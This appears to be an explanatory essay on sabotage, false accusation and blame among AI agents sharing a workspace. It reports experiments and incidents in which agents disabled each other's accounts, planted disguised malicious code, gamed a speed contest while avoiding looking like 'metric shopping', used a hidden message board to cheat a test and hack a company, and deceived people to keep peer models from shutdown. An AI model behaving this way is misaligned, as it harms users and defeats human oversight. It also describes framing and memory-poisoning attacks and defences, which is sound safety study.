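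The program could only be in one language at a time, so an agent that installed its own version displaced another agent's. Nobody had told the agents to harm each other, but all the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage the others' work while protecting their own. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that kept shutting down the others' programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's.

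Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. The rest never settled. The models differed widely:

| Model | How the runs ended |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Most ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours |
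| Opus 4.8 | Most settled within two hours |
| Mythos Preview | Most settled within two hours, some by a lock-out that the agents later reversed and replaced with a truce |
| Mythos 5 | 98% ended in a truce, again sometimes after a lock-out |

The 98% figure covers only how runs ended, so it makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was. Agents running the Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace. In one run, Mythos Preview reasoned that revoking the others' access would be "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed this against an endless fight that would leave the program unusable. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily better at coordinating, and can use force sooner.

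Agents reached truces when they realised that the others had conflicting orders and weren't hostile. In many of these runs, they apologised in commit messages or shared notes, removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to decide.

Some truces did not serve the users. In several runs, agents running Mythos 5 agreed to a contest in which the fastest version would win. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and one agent wrote in its reasoning that it should be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losing agents then gave up the program, abandoning their own users' instructions. This ended the fighting, but the agents had decided a question that the users who gave the conflicting instructions should have decided.

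### How a false accusation came true

At the start of each run, the belief that another agent was a saboteur was false. When an agent acted on this belief by disabling another's account, it became a saboteur itself, and its victim then had good reason to be suspicious.

Such fights are hard to investigate afterwards. An hour in, all three agents may have seen each other's versions, repeated the damage and hidden what they were doing, which are all signs of sabotage. An investigator who examined only that hour could correctly find that all three had committed sabotage, but wrongly conclude that one of them had meant harm from the beginning. To see how the fight began, the investigator needs records from before the first retaliation.

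A single hasty agent can start such a fight. Suppose each agent has a 10% chance of mistaking an ordinary overwrite for an attack and retaliating. If the agents judge independently, the chance that at least one retaliates is 27% with three agents and 65% with ten. Copies of one model probably don't judge independently, so a workspace full of them may escalate rarely or nearly every time, depending on the model.

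Anthropic's set-up also made conflict more likely than it would be in many workspaces. No version of the program could satisfy all three agents, whereas A and D in the billing program could both accept a version that rejects negative orders and records returns separately. At least some of the agents had administrator rights on the shared machine, which they needed to lock others out. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often agents would escalate after an ordinary accident.

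### Five ways to respond

Suppose B discovers that the billing program now rounds tax down, and suspects D of sabotage. B has several options, which differ in what they cost if D is innocent and in how D could exploit them if it isn't:

| Response | Cost if the suspicion is wrong | How a saboteur could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a copy and ask | A message and a short wait | It stalls while the damage continues, and learns what B has noticed |
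| Quarantine the suspect work | A good edit is late, along with everything that depends on it | It casts doubt on an urgent fix so that the group holds the fix back |
| Restore the earlier version | B destroys good work, and D may take B for a saboteur | It puts the damage in the same edit as a valuable fix, so that restoring the file loses both |
| Cut off the agent's access | The group loses a worker, which can no longer explain or repair anything | It frames an honest agent, or locks the others out first |
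| Call a human | The human loses time, and work may stop until an answer comes | It sends so many false reports that the human stops reading them, or accuses B first |

Asking another agent works only if it has time to answer. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe how agents invited objections during an incident in July 2026. OpenAI's agents had set up a hidden message board to help each other cheat on a cybersecurity test, and went on to hack the AI company Hugging Face. When a shared file disappeared and the agent responsible for it didn't respond, another agent tested its own copy, announced a countdown for objections, and then restored the file. The responsible agent later returned and thanked it. In a riskier case, an agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none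 came. Silence after 40 seconds is weak evidence of agreement if the other agents are in the middle of long tasks.

B can quarantine D's edit by moving it to a separate branch and leaving the main branch on the last version that passed the checks. This stops wrong invoices without destroying anything. The quarantine should cover as little as possible and end on a set date. Otherwise, D could block A's work indefinitely just by questioning it.

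If B restores the old file, it should do so in a new commit that states the reason, so that D can see what happened and reverse it. D may still restore its own version, and the two can end up overwriting each other repeatedly, as the coordinator and the saboteur did in the team of six.

Restoring the file may not repair all the damage either. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of groups of language-model agents, points out that removing the source of an attack doesn't undo effects that have already spread into memories, files, credentials or newly created agents. If C has already used the low tax figures in a monthly report, the report stays wrong after B corrects the program. B has to trace what depended on D's edit, repair each part and check the result. The review found that researchers test such recovery less directly than they test prevention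 and containment.

Cutting off D's access is the hardest response to justify on weak evidence, because when sabotage is rare, an agent with only one alarm against it is probably innocent. Exclusion also favours the agent with the most power over the machine, whether or not it is right. A group can reduce this risk by taking administrator rights away from individual agents and requiring agents with different owners to approve an exclusion. Even after D is excluded, its owner may be able to return under a new key.

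If B calls a human, it has to choose which one. B's user may know nothing about D's orders, and D's user may have ordered the sabotage. The users can avoid this problem by agreeing beforehand on someone to settle disputes. That person will need the evidence as well as the accusation, because D can accuse B just as confidently.

B can save a copy, keep D's edit off the main branch and ask D about it, all within a few minutes. The group loses little if D is innocent, and if D is guilty, the program has already stopped undercharging tax.

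### Repairing an agent instead of isolating it

If an attacker has corrupted an honest agent, for example with planted instructions, the group may be able to repair the agent and keep it working. AcMAS, Xu and colleagues' detector, does this by moving a suspect's activations towards the average of normal runs and having the model write its response again:

new activations = old activations + λ × (normal average − old activations)

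The strength of the correction, λ, rises linearly with the agent's suspicion score, from 0 at a score of 0.12, the threshold for raising an alarm, to 1 at a score of 0.35. If an agent scores 0.143, AcMAS moves its activations a tenth of the way toward the average. At 0.35 or above, AcMAS replaces them with the average. An honest agent that barely sets off the alarm therefore gets a mild correction, whereas isolation would remove it completely.

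AcMAS wrongly flagged about 4% to 7% of normal behaviour in the main tests, so its response to a suspicion can also affect agents that have done nothing wrong. Xu and colleagues compared repairing suspects with isolating them, using the same detector for both, on questions that five specialised agents had to answer together. Groups finished 98% of the tasks with repair and 68% with isolation, because the remaining agents couldn't do a missing specialist's job. Attacks succeeded 5% of the time with repair and 15% with isolation. A task counted as finished if the group gave any final answer, even a wrong one, but Xu and colleagues also report that repair restored nearly normal performance on tasks that were scored for correctness.

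Isolation would probably be less disruptive in the billing program, where A or C could take over D's work. Repair would also be harder, because only someone who controls D's model can change its activations. If D's user ordered the sabotage, that user has no reason to allow the repair and could give the same order again. In groups that work in rounds, AcMAS keeps updating its baseline for normal behaviour from recent activity, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't solved the problem of an attacker that shifts its behaviour gradually to avoid detection.

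### Framing an innocent agent

Some agents in Anthropic's experiment disguised their malicious code as another agent's. A saboteur can also frame an honest agent by getting it to do the damage.

In *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition*, Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026) studied groups in which each agent does part of a task and passes the rest to another agent of its choice. A malicious agent can give false instructions to an honest one, which then delivers the wrong answer to the user. Anyone who looks only at which agent delivered the answer will blame the honest one. In the billing program, D could add a false rounding rule to the shared notes and ask C to implement it. The harmful commit would then have C's name and valid signature on it.

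As a defence, Laws and colleagues have the agents sign a record of every action, including what they received and passed on. An auditor then checks the signatures and uses a language model to look for harmful instructions that broke no formal rule. In tests with two models, the auditor detected 98% of attacks and blamed the right agent. For these tests, the researchers assumed that malicious agents don't work together. If D and another agent worked together to mislead C, the record might be harder to interpret.

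An attack in an earlier session can also lead investigators to blame the wrong cause. *The Misattribution Gap* (2026) describes an attacker who plants an entry in the agents' shared memory. The entry passes the safety filters and later misleads an agent, and investigators blame the agent's model. Innocent agents can come under suspicion even when nobody is framing them. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) warns that systems for assigning blame may identify a harmless agent as malicious when the cause was in the environment or in how the agents depended on each other.

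A subtler way to frame an innocent agent is to make its action a real cause of the damage, as in the earlier example where D corrupts the rounding whenever A has committed something that day. PeerReview's protection of honest participants doesn't rule this out. Du and Chen show how to trace the damage back to D by replaying the day with D following its declared rules and everything else unchanged. If A's commit does no harm in the replay, then D's conduct made it harmful.

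Du and Chen prove that this kind of blame-shifting always leaves such evidence if nobody has stolen a signing key, all influence between agents passes through recorded messages, and the investigator can rerun the system exactly. Agents with different owners will rarely meet all three conditions. D may also have influenced C through an unrecorded file.

An AI model asked to read the logs and name the culprit may blame an agent when none is at fault. Du and Chen simulated 300 accidents without a culprit and gave them to AI judges. The judges blamed an agent in every run, although the instructions offered "NONE" as an answer. In another 74 accidents, an agent was at fault for failing to order a halt. The judges blamed an innocent agent in 67% to 100% of runs unless the list of candidates included the agent at fault. The judges ran on Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model, and newer models may do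 better. B should still ask whether any agent was at fault before asking which one, and include agents that failed to act among the possible answers.

### Whether agents protect each other

Even a well-founded suspicion doesn't help if the agent keeps it to itself. In April 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz published a study suggesting that AI models may protect one another. They gave seven models tasks that would lead to another model being shut down, and nobody asked the models to protect each other. *I’m Sorry Hal, I Can’t Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes an example in which a fictional company called OpenBrain told Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server. According to Fortune (2026), all seven models acted to preserve the other model, and the researchers wrote that the models had defied their instructions and deceived people.

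The researchers call this "peer-preservation". Dawn Song, the study's lead author, argued that companies increasingly use AI to monitor AI, and that this oversight fails if a monitor won't report a peer.

Critics questioned what the results mean. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) quotes John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai, who wasn't surprised that models trained on human writing would imitate human protectiveness. Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute objected to treating the models like people, and said the more robust view was that they were "just doing weird things". Other critics suggested that the models may have recognised they were being tested. Yujin Potter, one of the researchers, replied that the team had named an outcome and never claimed the models were motivated to protect their peers.

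In a shared workspace, the outcome matters whatever the motive. But refusing to shut down another model is different from keeping quiet about damage it has done. An agent could refuse to delete D and still report D's edit. Models also don't protect each other in every setting. In Anthropic's experiment, the copies readily disabled each other's accounts and programs.

### Agents that stayed silent or objected

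The July 2026 incident gives more direct evidence about reporting. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used the hidden message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, and Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's offices. They found that agents often recognised that they were acting outside their task, and sometimes questioned whether it was ethical. One noted that the attack was out of scope, but reasoned that its "peers" were "doing it" and continued.

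Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning for any attempt to alert humans. They found between three and six agents that had considered it, at most about one in 200, and none that had done it. The agents had three main reasons for staying silent:

- Some thought that reporting wasn't their task.
- Some saw no easy way to reach a human, and didn't look for one.
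- Some told the message board instead, treating it as an authority. One agent that found a private key in a log asked the board for urgent containment.

A few agents objected. One decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another was willing to keep using stolen credentials but not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third had found email credentials and asked the board whether it could write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the plan because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the third agent obeyed. This shows that one objection can stop a specific action, at least when an agent asks for permission first, but it did not stop the attack as a whole.

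The agents in this incident weren't typical. About 95% of them ran one unreleased OpenAI model, and most found the board while looking for a way to cheat. Anderson suggests in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that this may have made them easier to recruit, which could help explain why none is known to have reported the others. The investigators relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to search the records. The investigators noticed no lies, but couldn't rule out that the model had misled them.

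Agents behaved differently when they had someone to tell. In Wu and colleagues' teamwork tests, the leading models always reported a teammate that asked them to go along with a false or hidden result. In Anthropic's experiment, agents that reached a truce often asked for a human. These settings differ too much for a firm comparison, but they suggest an easy precaution. The users of a shared workspace can tell every agent that reporting damage is part of its job, and tell it which person to contact and how.

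Changing the models themselves is harder. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent made them more willing to defer to others, which may have helped the attack spread. Agents that defer less might refuse to join such an attack, but they might also fight over a shared program, as Anthropic's did. Training agents to resist hostile ones has also had side effects. In a simulated business competition, Claude models lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic attributed this partly to such training and partly to training on business tasks. When Anthropic trained Opus 4.8 without either, the behaviour disappeared.
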